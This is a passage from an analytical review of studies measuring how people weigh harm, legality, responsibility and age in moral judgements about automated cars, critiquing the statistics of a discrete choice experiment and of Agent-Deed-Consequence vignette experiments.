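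The mistake probably makes the results look weaker than they are. Some people give high ratings on any scale and others give low ones, so one person's two ratings tend to be similar, and a test that ignores this is usually less likely to detect a real difference. The four significant changes would probably still be significant in a paired test. The data are public, so another researcher could check.

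The p-values for fair innings (0.028) and arrival time (0.029) are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but Gros and colleagues do not count either change as significant and do not state what cut-off they used. A stricter cut-off would be sensible, because ten independent tests at 0.05 have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive if the stakes make no difference. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005, and only the four changes that Gros and colleagues count as significant fall below that. But a paired test might also bring fair innings and arrival time below 0.005, so the study gives little reason to treat either as unaffected by the stakes.

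Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a change. Gros and colleagues write that they considered effect sizes, but they report none. Their means and standard deviations imply that ratings for preservation of the car fell by about 1.5 standard deviations, while those for legality fell by about 0.5, the smallest of the four changes. Many participants still considered the law relevant in a life-or-death case.

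### Fairness in ordinary driving

Gros and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate harm in critical scenarios, while "fairness and adherence to rules" seem more prominent in non-critical ones. Their table contradicts the claim about fairness. Moral responsibility was rated 3.11 in critical scenarios and 2.89 in non-critical ones, and fair innings was rated 3.08 and 2.59. Both were also rated higher in critical scenarios by the group that saw animations. The lottery, which they classify as a matter of fairness, was rated higher in critical scenarios too.

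Legality is the only one of the paper's four fairness attributes whose ratings fell in critical scenarios. The conclusion holds if "fairness" means obeying traffic rules, but few readers would take it that way. More accurately, who deserves protection seemed at least as relevant in critical scenarios as in ordinary driving, while the car's obedience to the law seemed less relevant. The paper's final section adds that attributes "like autonomy" depend more on context, although participants did not rate autonomy.

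The claim that most participants followed a utilitarian theory in critical scenarios has a similar problem. Ranking physical harm above the law and the car fits utilitarianism, but it also fits a strict duty never to sacrifice a person for property. Moral responsibility and fair innings, which scored above legality, are reasons to depart from minimising total harm.

### Urgency, loss aversion and framing

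Gros and colleagues offer three alternative explanations for the changes. Participants may have concentrated on direct harm because they read critical scenarios as calling for immediate action. They may have been loss-averse, giving possible losses more weight than equal gains. Or the wording may have influenced them, for instance by stressing uncertainty and so encouraging caution. The researchers propose varying the framing and testing decisions in real-time simulations.

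Urgency is the most plausible of the three, because the failed brakes make the critical scenarios urgent. A car approaching a school at speed may be likely to kill someone unless it slows down, but still have ample time to brake. If urgency is what makes people care less about the law, high stakes alone would not justify designing the car to switch to different weights in that case.

Loss aversion explains less because, although it could account for the higher ratings of injury and distress, damage to the car is also a loss, and its rating fell sharply. Framing is hard to assess without the full wording of the scenarios, but judging by the printed examples, the critical scenarios seem to involve less uncertainty, since the car is going to hit somebody.

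Gros and colleagues also compare driving to medicine. They write that the traditional principles of biomedical ethics proved insufficient for allocating scarce resources during the COVID-19 pandemic, and experts proposed new rules for triage. They argue that a car could likewise have a special function for critical situations. But triage rules exist because doctors cannot treat everyone, and a patient with a fatal illness does not make them necessary if there is enough medicine. By this analogy, a car would need special rules when it cannot avoid hitting someone, not whenever there is a deadly risk.

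## Choices between combinations of harms

In a discrete choice experiment, people have to decide whether injury or legality should give way, even if they would rate the two as equally relevant. The researcher describes two or more options by the levels of their attributes, asks which option people prefer, and repeats the question with different combinations of levels. A statistical model then estimates how much each change of level contributed to the choices.

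Gros and colleagues ran such an experiment with 89 people at a Dutch university and published it in December 2025. Most participants were students aged 18 to 24, and only 8 per cent relied mainly on a car. The researchers dropped two people after checks for inattentive answers, leaving 87. They call the study a proof of concept, and Gros describes it in her dissertation as showing feasibility. But they also conclude that the relative weights "shifted significantly" between critical and non-critical scenarios, which is a claim about people's values.

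### The choice tasks

The options varied in six attributes: physical, psychological and environmental harm, legality, moral responsibility and fair innings. For moral responsibility, the victim had run onto the road without looking, been distracted, been on a crosswalk, or been pushed. For fair innings, the victim was over 80, aged 50 to 70, aged 20 to 49, or a child.

In one of the non-critical tasks from Gros and colleagues, both options leave someone with a minor injury and little distress. Under option 1, the car commits a minor infraction, such as briefly entering a bus-only lane, and does major environmental damage. The victim is over 80 and was pushed. Under option 2, the car commits a severe violation, such as running a red light, but does almost no environmental damage. The victim is between 20 and 49 and bears no responsibility. Participants could also pick "no choice", which meant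 the car took no action.

No task mixed critical outcomes (severe injury or death) with non-critical ones (minor injury or none), because the researchers expected participants to avoid the serious harm every time and ignore everything else. This keeps physical harm from dominating the other attributes, but it also means that participants never had to decide whether the car should break the law to reduce a death to a minor injury. The resulting goal function handles such cases with a fixed rule rather than an estimated weight.

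Some of the ten people who tried out an earlier version found it incoherent that a victim could die or be disabled with little or no distress, so the final critical tasks showed only the two highest levels of psychological harm. The non-critical tasks kept all four levels.

These levels allow 1,024 critical outcomes and more than half a million pairs, so a researcher has to select. Useful pairs require participants to give up one attribute for another. If the lawful option also did less damage in every task, nobody could tell whether participants cared about the law or the damage. An orthogonal design avoids this by varying the attributes independently. Gros and colleagues used an efficient design instead. Their software used expected weights to search for tasks that would keep the errors in the estimates small. It produced 12 critical and 18 non-critical tasks, and each participant answered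 a random 24 of the 30. That gave 837 critical and 1,251 non-critical observations.

### From choices to coefficients

The multinomial logit model gives each option a score, V, by adding the coefficients for its attribute levels. The econometrics lecture notes *Week 4* illustrate the two-option version with a commuter choosing between driving and taking the bus, where V depends on the time and cost of each. The commuter's choice also depends on things the researcher cannot observe, such as a dislike of crowds. The model treats these as random, so a higher score makes an option more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it.

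With two actions and a "no choice" option, the probability of choosing option 1 is:

P(1) = e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + e^V₀)

V₀ is a constant for "no choice", which has no attribute levels. Each of the two actions also has a constant, which captures any tendency to pick the first or second option regardless of its content.

In the printed task, the study's non-critical coefficients give scores of −1.51 for option 1, −1.10 for option 2 and −3.48 for "no choice", which predict shares of about 38, 57 and 5 per cent. Option 2 has the largest share even though it involves the worse violation, mainly because option 1 does so much environmental damage. Only differences between scores affect these predictions. For example, the natural logarithm of the odds between the two actions, ln(P(1)/P(2)), equals the difference between their scores, V₁ − V₂, which is −0.41 here.

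The software estimates the coefficients by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. In this task, a participant who chose option 2 contributes ln 0.57, or −0.56, to a total called the log-likelihood, and one who chose option 1 contributes ln 0.38, or −0.97. The software adjusts all the coefficients together until the total over all answers is as high as possible.

### The unknown scale

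The coefficients depend on how consistently people answer as well as on what they value. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* writes the value of an option as:

U = βa + ε/σ

Here a stands for the attribute levels, β for their weights and ε for the random part. A larger σ means less randomness. Because σ is unobserved, the standard model sets it to 1. This amounts to multiplying the whole equation by σ, so the estimated coefficients are σβ, not β.

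If a violation always counts as 1 point of harm and a toppled light pole as 0.8, but answers are twice as random when somebody may die, the estimates are 1 and 0.8 in the non-critical data and 0.5 and 0.4 in the critical data. The ratio between the two harms is 1.25 in both datasets because σ, the scale of the randomness, cancels out.

Health economists face the same problem when they compare groups of patients or staff. *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy*, a systematic review, warns that differences between coefficients from separate data sets may reflect differences in scale, and recommends comparing quantities such as willingness to pay instead. Willingness to pay is generally a ratio of two coefficients, as the course slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* explain. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*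 estimates separate models for four groups of trainees and compares how much salary each group would give up for better conditions, rather than comparing the raw coefficients.

Critical and non-critical traffic scenarios could easily differ in scale. According to *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A*, researchers think that randomness in choices varies with the complexity of the task. Choosing who dies may be harder than choosing who gets bruised. Yet Gros and colleagues mostly compare raw coefficients. For instance, harming someone with no responsibility has a coefficient of −1.89 in critical scenarios and −0.72 in non-critical ones. They infer from this that responsibility has more moral weight when lives are at stake, but that inference requires comparing ratios of coefficients.

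### The coefficients

The table gives the coefficients from the two models, with standard errors in brackets. A lower coefficient means a level makes an option less attractive.

| Attribute | Level | Non-critical | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | 1.09 (0.20) | not shown |
| | Minor injury | −0.03 (0.21) | not shown |
| | Severe injury | not shown | 0.45 (0.09) |
| | Death | not shown | −0.70 (0.08) |
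| Psychological harm | None | 0.02 (0.10) | not shown |
| | Low distress | −0.19 (0.13) | not shown |
| | Moderate distress | −0.53 (0.31) | −0.99 (0.20) |
| | Severe trauma | −1.99 (0.25) | −1.54 (0.18) |
| Moral responsibility | Full | −0.23 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.53) |
| | Partial | −0.34 (0.22) | −1.40 (0.35) |
| | None | −0.72 (0.17) | −1.89 (0.37) |
| | Pushed | −0.91 (0.13) | −1.47 (0.35) |
| Fair innings | Over 80 | −0.48 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.19) |
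| | 50–70 | −0.29 (0.24) | −0.33 (0.20) |
| | 20–49 | −0.63 (0.20) | −1.77 (0.63) |
| | Child | −0.80 (0.13) | −1.30 (0.66) |
| Legality | Fully legal | 0.02 (0.12) | 0.00 (0.41) |
| | Minor infraction | −0.58 (0.12) | −1.71 (0.38) |
| | Moderate infraction | −0.65 (0.32) | −1.24 (0.32) |
| | Severe violation | −0.99 (0.27) | −1.87 (0.26) |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | −0.34 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.29) |
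| | Low | −0.32 (0.11) | 0.49 (0.43) |
| | Moderate | −0.54 (0.14) | −0.41 (0.31) |
| | High | −1.00 (0.14) | −0.60 (0.27) |

Every option in the critical scenarios involved either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference between the two coefficients is informative. Adding 1 to both coefficients and subtracting 1 from the constants of both actions would leave every prediction unchanged. The positive coefficient for a severe injury is therefore not evidence that participants liked severe injuries. A death is 1.15 points worse than a severe injury, which is the expected direction.

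The same holds for the other attributes, since every option has some level of legality, damage and so on. Gros and colleagues say that the first level of each attribute is a baseline of zero, but in the non-critical model the first levels are not zero. In the critical model, four of the first levels are zero but still have standard errors, which a fixed baseline would not have. It is safest to use the differences between levels of the same attribute and ignore their distance from zero.

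This also undermines the paper's significance tests, because they compare each coefficient with zero. The coefficients for moderate distress and severe trauma are both highly significant in critical scenarios, but the informative quantity is the difference between them, which is 0.55. Gros and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the two estimates, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.38, so it could well be due to chance.

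### Legality compared with the other attributes

At first sight, high environmental damage and a severe violation count almost equally in non-critical scenarios, with coefficients of −1.00 and −0.99. In critical scenarios the coefficients are −0.60 and −1.87, so the violation seems to count about three times as much as the damage.

Part of this shift comes from where the zero point lies. In the non-critical model, minimal damage has a coefficient of −0.34 and high damage has one of −1.00, so the difference between them is only 0.66. The difference between fully legal driving and a severe violation is 1.01. The violation therefore counts 1.5 times as much as the damage in non-critical scenarios and 3.1 times as much in critical ones. Legality still gains weight relative to environmental harm in critical scenarios, but by a factor of two instead of three.

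The next table applies the same calculation to the other attributes. The last two columns divide the negative effect of a severe violation by the negative effect of the change in that row. Gros and colleagues publish the coefficients used to calculate these ratios, but not the ratios themselves.

| Change of level | Cost, non-critical | Cost, critical | Violation relative to it, non-critical | Violation relative to it, critical |
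|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully legal to severe violation | 1.01 | 1.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal to high environmental damage | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | 1.46 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Victim fully responsible to not responsible | 0.49 | 1.89 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Victim over 80 to a child | 0.32 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The cost of a violation nearly doubled, the two costs that depend on who the victim is roughly quadrupled, and the cost of trauma fell by more than half, whereas a difference in scale would have multiplied every cost by the same factor. Taken at face value, these changes mean that legality mattered more relative to environmental and psychological harm and less relative to responsibility and age.

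The ratios have no published error margins, so it is unclear how far to trust them. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of similar studies in health care, criticises researchers who omit these margins, apparently assuming that the ratio of two statistically significant coefficients must also be significant. It recommends using either the delta method or the Krinsky–Robb method. The delta method derives a ratio's error from the standard errors of the two coefficients and the correlation between them. The Krinsky–Robb method draws thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, calculates the ratio for each, and measures how widely the results spread.

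Both methods require correlations that the paper gives only for selected pairs. If the errors were independent, the rise from 1.5 to 3.1 would be about one standard error, which is far from conclusive. The errors are not independent, so this estimate is rough.

The result also depends on which levels are compared. Moderate environmental damage, such as a toppled light pole, counts for 0.20 in non-critical scenarios and 0.41 in critical ones. A severe legal violation counts about five times as much in both. The trend reverses when the step from a minor infraction to a severe violation is compared with the step from low to high damage, and the ratio falls from 0.6 in non-critical scenarios to 0.15 in critical ones. The apparent gain for legality comes from the step between obeying the law and breaking it at all.

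### Why the choices and the ratings disagree

When Gros and colleagues asked people to rate each attribute, legality scored lower in critical scenarios than in non-critical ones. They write that legal infractions in the choice study carried "greater relative weight in non-critical settings", which would agree with the ratings. This is true relative to responsibility and age, but not relative to environmental or psychological harm.

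Environmental harm has no rating to compare with the choices. The two studies conflict directly only on psychological harm. As the stakes increased, its rating rose, but in the choices it became less important relative to every other attribute. The attribute probably meant different things in the two studies. The ratings mostly reflected a family's grief, while the choice study described an individual's reaction, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, which makes little sense for a victim who has died.

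For legality, the purpose of the violation may explain more. People asked to rate how much the law matters when lives are at stake are likely to imagine that breaking it could save someone. In the critical choice tasks, somebody was disabled or killed under both options. Breaking the law could at most reduce that person's harm from death to severe injury, and sometimes it didn't help them at all. People may care little about a car running a red light if that prevents a death, but care a good deal if somebody dies anyway. They may also blame a car more for a death if it was breaking the law at the time. If either explanation is right, legality has no single weight in critical scenarios, and a designer would have to consider what the violation accomplishes.

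Participants' explanations fit the ratings better than the coefficients do. All of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, but only 13 per cent said so of legality, and 21 per cent thought that a car should never consider it. Few mentioned the law when describing how they had decided. These answers cover all the tasks together, so they cannot show whether a shift occurred. Such explanations also do not always match people's choices. Many participants called fair innings ethically problematic, yet the victim's age clearly affected their decisions.

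There is also a less interesting possibility, which is that the critical coefficients for legality are wrong.

### More unknowns than tasks

In the critical model, a death lowers an option's score by 1.15 points more than a severe injury does, while a brief detour into a bus-only lane lowers it by 1.71. If a car must either stay within the law and kill someone or enter the bus lane and leave the same person disabled, and everything else is equal, the model predicts that more than 60 per cent of those who choose an action will choose the death. This is hard to believe of people who unanimously put physical harm first. Gros and colleagues themselves conclude that physical and psychological harm influenced choices most and that legality had less influence.

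The coefficients for the three kinds of violation look odd too. The penalty for entering the bus lane is almost as large as the one for running a red light and larger than the one for speeding in a residential area. Low environmental damage appears to be better than minimal damage, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The number of tasks is a likely explanation. For each task, the answers in favour of option 1 or option 2 yield one number, the odds between them, so the 12 critical tasks yield 12 numbers. These cannot determine the model's 15 unknowns: one difference for physical harm, one for psychological harm, three for each of the other four attributes, and any general preference for the first option. The rest of the information has to come from the "no choice" answers, and participants gave only 72 of those across both kinds of task. The non-critical model has only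 a slight advantage, with 18 tasks and 17 unknowns.

More participants answering the same 12 tasks would have made the 12 numbers more precise, but would not have solved the problem, because there would still have been only 12 of them.

The same shortage also causes high correlations between the estimates. Correlations exceeded 0.8 in absolute value for 13 pairs of coefficients in the critical model and 30 pairs in the non-critical model. When two estimates are this strongly correlated, the data cannot easily separate the two effects, so an error in one estimate goes along with an error in the other. Gros and colleagues partly interpret the correlations as facts about moral psychology. For example, the coefficients for a victim who was pushed and for moderate environmental damage correlate at 0.76, and they suggest that participants may have seen a connection between the two. They also mention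 that the design could have produced this pattern, which is much more plausible.

Before testing the models' predictions, the researchers removed or merged the most troublesome coefficients, leaving about 14 in each model. The published coefficients come from the full models.

### How well the models fit

Gros and colleagues report a McFadden's rho-squared of 0.43 for the critical model, which they call a strong fit, and 0.46 for the non-critical model. This measure is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a baseline. The models' log-likelihoods are −523.92 and −741.48, which give the reported values if the baseline assigns each of the three options a one-third chance.

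That baseline is easy to beat. Participants picked "no choice" only 3.4 per cent of the time, so a model that had learned nothing except that people rarely opt out would already score well. The published log-likelihoods also allow a comparison with harder baselines, which the paper does not make:

| Baseline | Non-critical | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| One-third for each of the three options | 0.46 | 0.43 |
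| 3.4 per cent for "no choice", the rest split evenly | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| A coin toss between the two actions | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The coin toss is slightly too hard a baseline because its score assumes that nobody opted out, while the model is penalised for every "no choice" answer it failed to predict. The middle row is a fairer comparison, although it assumes that people opted out equally often in both kinds of scenario. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the options participants chose was 53 per cent in critical scenarios and 55 per cent in non-critical ones.

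The researchers also tested the simplified models on answers not used to fit them. They divided the data into five parts, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. Excluding "no choice" answers, the models correctly predicted the chosen action 63.8 per cent of the time on average (range 57.5 to 66.6 per cent), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

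So the answers are not random, but this test is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new situation. The parts contain 417 or 418 answers each, and neither number is a multiple of 24, so the split must have been by answer, not by person. The models therefore predicted further answers to the same 30 tasks, largely from the same people. Predicting the more popular option in each task would probably have worked about as well, without using any attributes. A car will meet combinations that no participant saw, and testing for that requires fitting the models to some of the tasks and predicting the answers to the others.

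No single set of weights could have predicted every participant's choices, because the participants disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for unanimity, was 0.29. Gros and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, and the low number of inattentive participants supports that explanation. But some participants also said that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. The questionnaire included a repeated task that could have shown how often this happened, but the paper does not report the result. The researchers cite participants' switching between options in 56 per cent of consecutive tasks as a sign of careful attention, although someone who tossed a coin would also switch about half the time.

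Disagreement among participants also makes the two kinds of scenario harder to compare. The multinomial logit model uses the same coefficients for every participant. If half of them insist on the law when lives are at stake and the other half disregard it, the model estimates a moderate weight that fits neither group. Gros and colleagues suggest using a mixed logit model, which lets weights vary from person to person, once they have a larger sample.

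### Testing for a difference in weights

The separate models do not show that the weights differ, because two models fitted to different data always produce different coefficients. A proper test would fit a single model to all the answers, with the same weights for critical and non-critical scenarios but a different scale for each. *Patient preferences do matter*, a study of breast cancer patients in six European countries, used such a model and found that only Ireland's scale differed significantly from that of Poland, the reference country.

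For the traffic data, the two separate models have a combined log-likelihood of −1,265.4. Both kinds of scenario include the same 13 differences between levels, so a joint model with one extra parameter for scale would impose 12 restrictions. By the usual 5 per cent criterion, the weights differ if the joint model's log-likelihood is below about −1,275.9. The data are public, so anyone could run this test. It would need a correction because each person answered 24 times, and the standard version, which treats all the answers as independent, would give a significant result too often.

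The same data cannot make up for the missing tasks. A new experiment could show each of 30 or more combinations of the other attributes twice, once with a minor injury under both options and once with a death under both. Differences in the answers could then not come from differences in the combinations, as they can in a comparison of 12 tasks with 18 others.

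## Judgements of character, action and outcome at low and high stakes

Researchers can also measure moral weights by asking people to judge a finished event. For instance, participants might say how acceptable a parent's conduct was when the parent sped through a yellow light and hit another car. These judgements can include the driver's character, which Gros and colleagues do not include among their attributes. One experiment of this kind compared a low-stakes story with a high-stakes one, and its results at first seem to show clearly that moral weights change with the stakes.

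### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model in 2014. According to the model, people judge a situation by combining three quick and mostly unconscious evaluations: of the agent's character and intentions, of the deed itself, and of its consequences. Like augmented utilitarianism, the model links these to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism. It is meant to explain why all three theories appeal to people and why each can lead to conclusions most people reject. A strict ban on lying, for example, would apply even to someone hiding a murderer's intended victims.

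The model makes its clearest predictions when the evaluations of character, action and outcome agree. It predicts that people approve if all three are good and disapprove if all three are bad. In mixed cases, people may excuse a bad outcome when a good person has acted well. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (Sattler, Dubljević and Racine, 2023) gives the example of a brave woman who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, but the baby dies. The model does not specify how much each element counts, so researchers have to determine the weights through experiments.

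### Factorial vignettes

In a factorial vignette experiment, researchers independently vary several elements of a vignette, a short description of a situation, and keep the rest of the text the same. If the agent, the deed and the consequence can each be good or bad, there are eight versions. Participants read either randomly assigned versions or all eight. The effect of the deed is the average rating of the four versions with the good deed minus the average rating of the four with the bad deed. If this effect is larger for a good agent than for a bad one, the agent and the deed interact.

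Each effect is a kind of swing weight, so a more extreme pair of descriptions will usually have a larger effect.

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, ran the first direct test of the ADC model. They wrote seven stories, dropped one after four experts reviewed them, and dropped two more because people in trial interviews kept asking for clarification. Philosophers then rated how bad the individual elements of the remaining four stories were. In two stories, the good and bad versions of these elements did not differ as intended, so those were dropped too. This left one low-stakes story and one high-stakes story, so the comparison of stakes depends on a single pair.

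### A syphilis scare and a hijacking

In the low-stakes story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. Depending on the version, he has been "cheating on" or "loyal to" his wife for the past couple of years, and he decides to "lie to her this time" or "tell her the truth" about the suspected syphilis. Two weeks later, he is either "ill and his wife has the first symptoms of syphilis" or "healthy and it was a false alarm".

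In the high-stakes story, an armed jewel thief hijacks a small plane. One passenger, a martial arts instructor, strongly wants to keep either "the stolen jewels" or "innocent people out of harm's way". A stray shot could crash the plane. He decides either to "cripple" the thief with a blow to the neck or to "calm" him. As a result, the pilot and four passengers either "die" or "are saved".

Participants rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("absolutely"), once for themselves and once for society. The researchers averaged the two answers, which were very similar. In experiment 1, 525 people recruited online rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In experiment 2, 786 people read one random version of each story. The table shows how many points the average rating rose when an element changed from bad to good.

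| Element | Syphilis, experiment 1 | Syphilis, experiment 2 | Hijacking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequence | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

In the syphilis story, the deed mattered most and the consequence least, while in the hijacking story the consequence mattered most and the agent least. Dubljević and colleagues do not report a test of the differences between the stories, but going by their published statistics, each difference is more than six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

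### How the elements combine

The effects in the table are averages and hide some large interactions. The published coefficients for experiment 2 imply these mean ratings for the eight versions of each story:

| Agent | Deed | Consequence | Syphilis | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Good | Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Bad | Good | Bad | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Bad | Bad | Good | 2.8 | 7.7 |
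| Good | Good | Bad | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Good | Bad | Good | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Bad | Good | Good | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Good | Good | Good | 8.8 | 9.2 |

In the syphilis story, good character and a good deed reinforced each other. Telling the truth raised a cheating husband's rating by about 3 points and a loyal husband's by more than 5. Loyalty did not improve the rating of a man who lied and whose wife fell ill. Some people in the trial interviews said that a loyal man who lied may only have lacked the opportunity to cheat.

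The outcome mattered most for the loyal husband who lied. He scored 4.3 when the alarm was false and 1.9 when his wife fell ill. When he told the truth, the outcome made little difference to his score.

In the hijacking, a good motive, action or outcome mattered more when the others were bad. If the instructor wanted the jewels, calming the thief instead of crippling him raised ratings by 2.4 points when everyone died, but only about 1 point when everyone survived. The instructor's motive made a clear difference only when he crippled the thief and everyone died.

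Dubljević and colleagues suggest that higher stakes may change how the elements combine, but they say the particular stories may also be responsible. The rating scale is another possible explanation, because all four versions in which the passengers survived scored between 7.7 and 9.2, which left little room for a good motive or a gentler method to raise the rating.

### Did the stakes cause the difference?

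The consequence ranges from good health to a curable disease in one story and from rescue to five deaths in the hijacking. The wider range should make its effect larger there, even if people give consequences the same weight in both stories (the range effect).

The philosophers' ratings of the agent, deed and outcome support this explanation. Ratings of the good and bad outcomes differed by 0.65 standard deviations in the syphilis story and 1.02 in the hijacking. The gap fell from 1.13 to 0.74 for the agent and from 1.43 to 1.16 for the deed. All three gaps changed in the same direction as the effects in experiment 2, though by smaller proportions. This is only a rough check, because each comparison involved about 50 to 60 people and the researchers seem to have standardised the scores separately for each story.

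A wider range of outcomes cannot by itself explain why the agent and the deed had smaller effects in the hijacking, because under an additive formula with fixed weights, a lie lowers the rating by the same number of points whether or not anyone dies. But the stories involve different deeds. Lying to one's wife about a possible infection is a clear wrong, whereas crippling a man who is pointing a gun at passengers is arguably defence of others, and participants rated it 8.3 when the motive was good and everyone survived. Years of infidelity are also a different kind of fault from a passing desire for stolen jewels. The smaller effects could reflect smaller differences between the good and bad versions of the agent and the deed.

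The scenarios also differ in how the action affects the outcome. In the hijacking, what the instructor does determines whether people live or die. The husband's lie does not affect whether he has syphilis, although warning his wife might protect her. Participants were rating what the man did, so they had less reason to hold the outcome against the husband.

The rating scale also makes the two stories hard to compare. Five deaths had only 2.4 times the effect on ratings of two cases of a curable disease, although hardly anyone would say they are only 2.4 times as bad. People probably adjust how they use the scale to suit each story. If so, a point doesn't represent the same amount of moral value in both stories, and comparing raw effects cannot show whether a weight has changed.

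The outcome's effect also depends on whether each person sees one version of a story or several. In the syphilis story, the effect more than doubled from experiment 1, where people saw every version, to experiment 2, where they saw only one. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports that a bad outcome likewise increased blame when different people judged the lucky and unlucky cases, but not significantly when the same people judged both. People who see the cases together may notice that only luck separates them. Experiment 2 showed each person only one version of both stories, so this cannot explain the difference between the stories. But the syphilis results show that the outcome's effect can double without any change in the stakes.

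Dubljević and colleagues conclude that no element is always the strongest and that the strength of each seems to depend on the context. Their results support this conclusion but do not show that the stakes are the part of the context that matters.

### Low-stakes traffic stories

Pflanzer and colleagues applied the ADC model to driving by surveying 274 philosophers with at least a master's degree. In the first story, a caring or abusive parent is late for school when the light turns yellow. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. In the second, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to an animal hospital. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and either arrives safely or has an accident. Each philosopher rated one version of each story on the same 10-point scale.

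Across both stories, obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 2.73 points and avoiding a collision raised it by 1.08. The published test statistic implies that good character added about 2.1 points. As in the syphilis story, the deed had the largest effect and the consequence the smallest.

However, these averages combine two stories in which the effects of all three elements differed significantly. A model based on the elements and the philosophers' ethical leanings explained about 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of the school story, but only about 8 per cent for the pet story, a result not distinguishable from chance. The researchers then repeated their analysis without the pet story. Both stories had low stakes and the same people rated both, so the effects of the elements can change a great deal even when the stakes do not.

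In the school story, good character again increased the effect of a good deed. Stopping at the light raised the rating from 4.6 to 7.8 for the caring parent, but only from 2.9 to 4.7 for the abusive one.

### Realistic traffic simulations

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave 457 professional ethicists slightly adapted versions of the same two stories. About half read the stories and the others watched them as animated videos. Overall, good character added 2.39 points, avoiding a collision added 1.05, and obeying the rule added 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

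That small average combines two opposite effects. Obeying the rule raised ratings by 1.66 points among those who watched the videos but lowered them by 1.37 among those who read the text. The second result is surprising because Pflanzer and colleagues had used similar texts and participants and found a clear preference for obeying the rule. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that the ethicists may have seen an offence such as passing a stop sign as a mere breach of convention. Until someone explains the reversal, neither figure is a sound basis for deciding how much weight a car should give to traffic rules.

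In their second study, 146 students watched traffic scenes on a 360-degree screen. The researchers added three stories to the original two: a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital encounters a cow, a driver has to make way for an ambulance on a mountain road, and a fire marshal deals with a riot. Each student rated 15 scenes. Good character raised personal acceptability by 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rules and 0.73 for a good outcome. Ratings of acceptability to society showed the same pattern. The researchers left out the versions in which all three elements were good or all three were bad, so the study did not test the model's clearest predictions.

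Character had the strongest effect overall in both studies, but the contrast in character was also extreme. The two original stories open with striking scenes, such as a parent mistreating a child or a man being violent towards a dog, while the worst outcome is a non-lethal collision. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strong cues may have made character seem more important relative to the other elements, which is another instance of the range effect. A contrast between a patient driver and an impatient one would be closer to what an automated car could display.

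A person's preferred moral theory made less difference than one might expect. In the hijacking scenario, people who said that consequences matter to them reacted more strongly to the outcome, but people who said that duties and rules matter also did so, to a lesser extent. Neither the philosophers nor the ethicists in the traffic studies weighted the elements differently according to their preferred theory. Both groups of researchers see this as encouraging for anyone who wants to give cars widely acceptable rules. However, Pflanzer and colleagues found more variation within schools of ethics than between them, so individuals may disagree even where the schools agree.

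### Comparing the low-stakes stories

Sattler and colleagues found another low-stakes result in a study of 1,349 employed people in Germany. In their story, Alexandra is either lazy or dedicated. She prepares for a team meeting by either taking the illegal drug speed or reading the relevant documents, and her group's ideas turn out worse or better than other groups'. Her action had by far the largest effect on how acceptable people found her conduct. When she took the drug, neither her character nor the outcome made a significant difference.

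All these experiments used a 10-point scale of acceptability, so their effects can be set side by side, if only roughly:

| Story | Stakes | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis (Dubljević and colleagues, experiment 2) | Low | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Workplace (Sattler and colleagues) | Low | 0.51 | 3.14 | 1.27 |
| Traffic, philosophers (Pflanzer and colleagues) | Low | 2.1 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
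| Traffic, ethicists (Cecchini and colleagues) | Low | 2.39 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Traffic, students, personal ratings (Cecchini and colleagues) | Low | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Hijacking (Dubljević and colleagues) | High | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |

The workplace figure for the consequence is based on the assumption that the published table swapped a mean and a standard deviation, the only reading that fits the table's other numbers.

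The effect of the agent is almost the same in the hijacking story as in the workplace story, and the effect of the deed is well within the low-stakes range, so neither is evidence of anything specific to high stakes. Only the effect of the consequence is clearly outside the range of the other studies, and five deaths should increase that effect even if the weights are fixed.

### Changing the severity within one story

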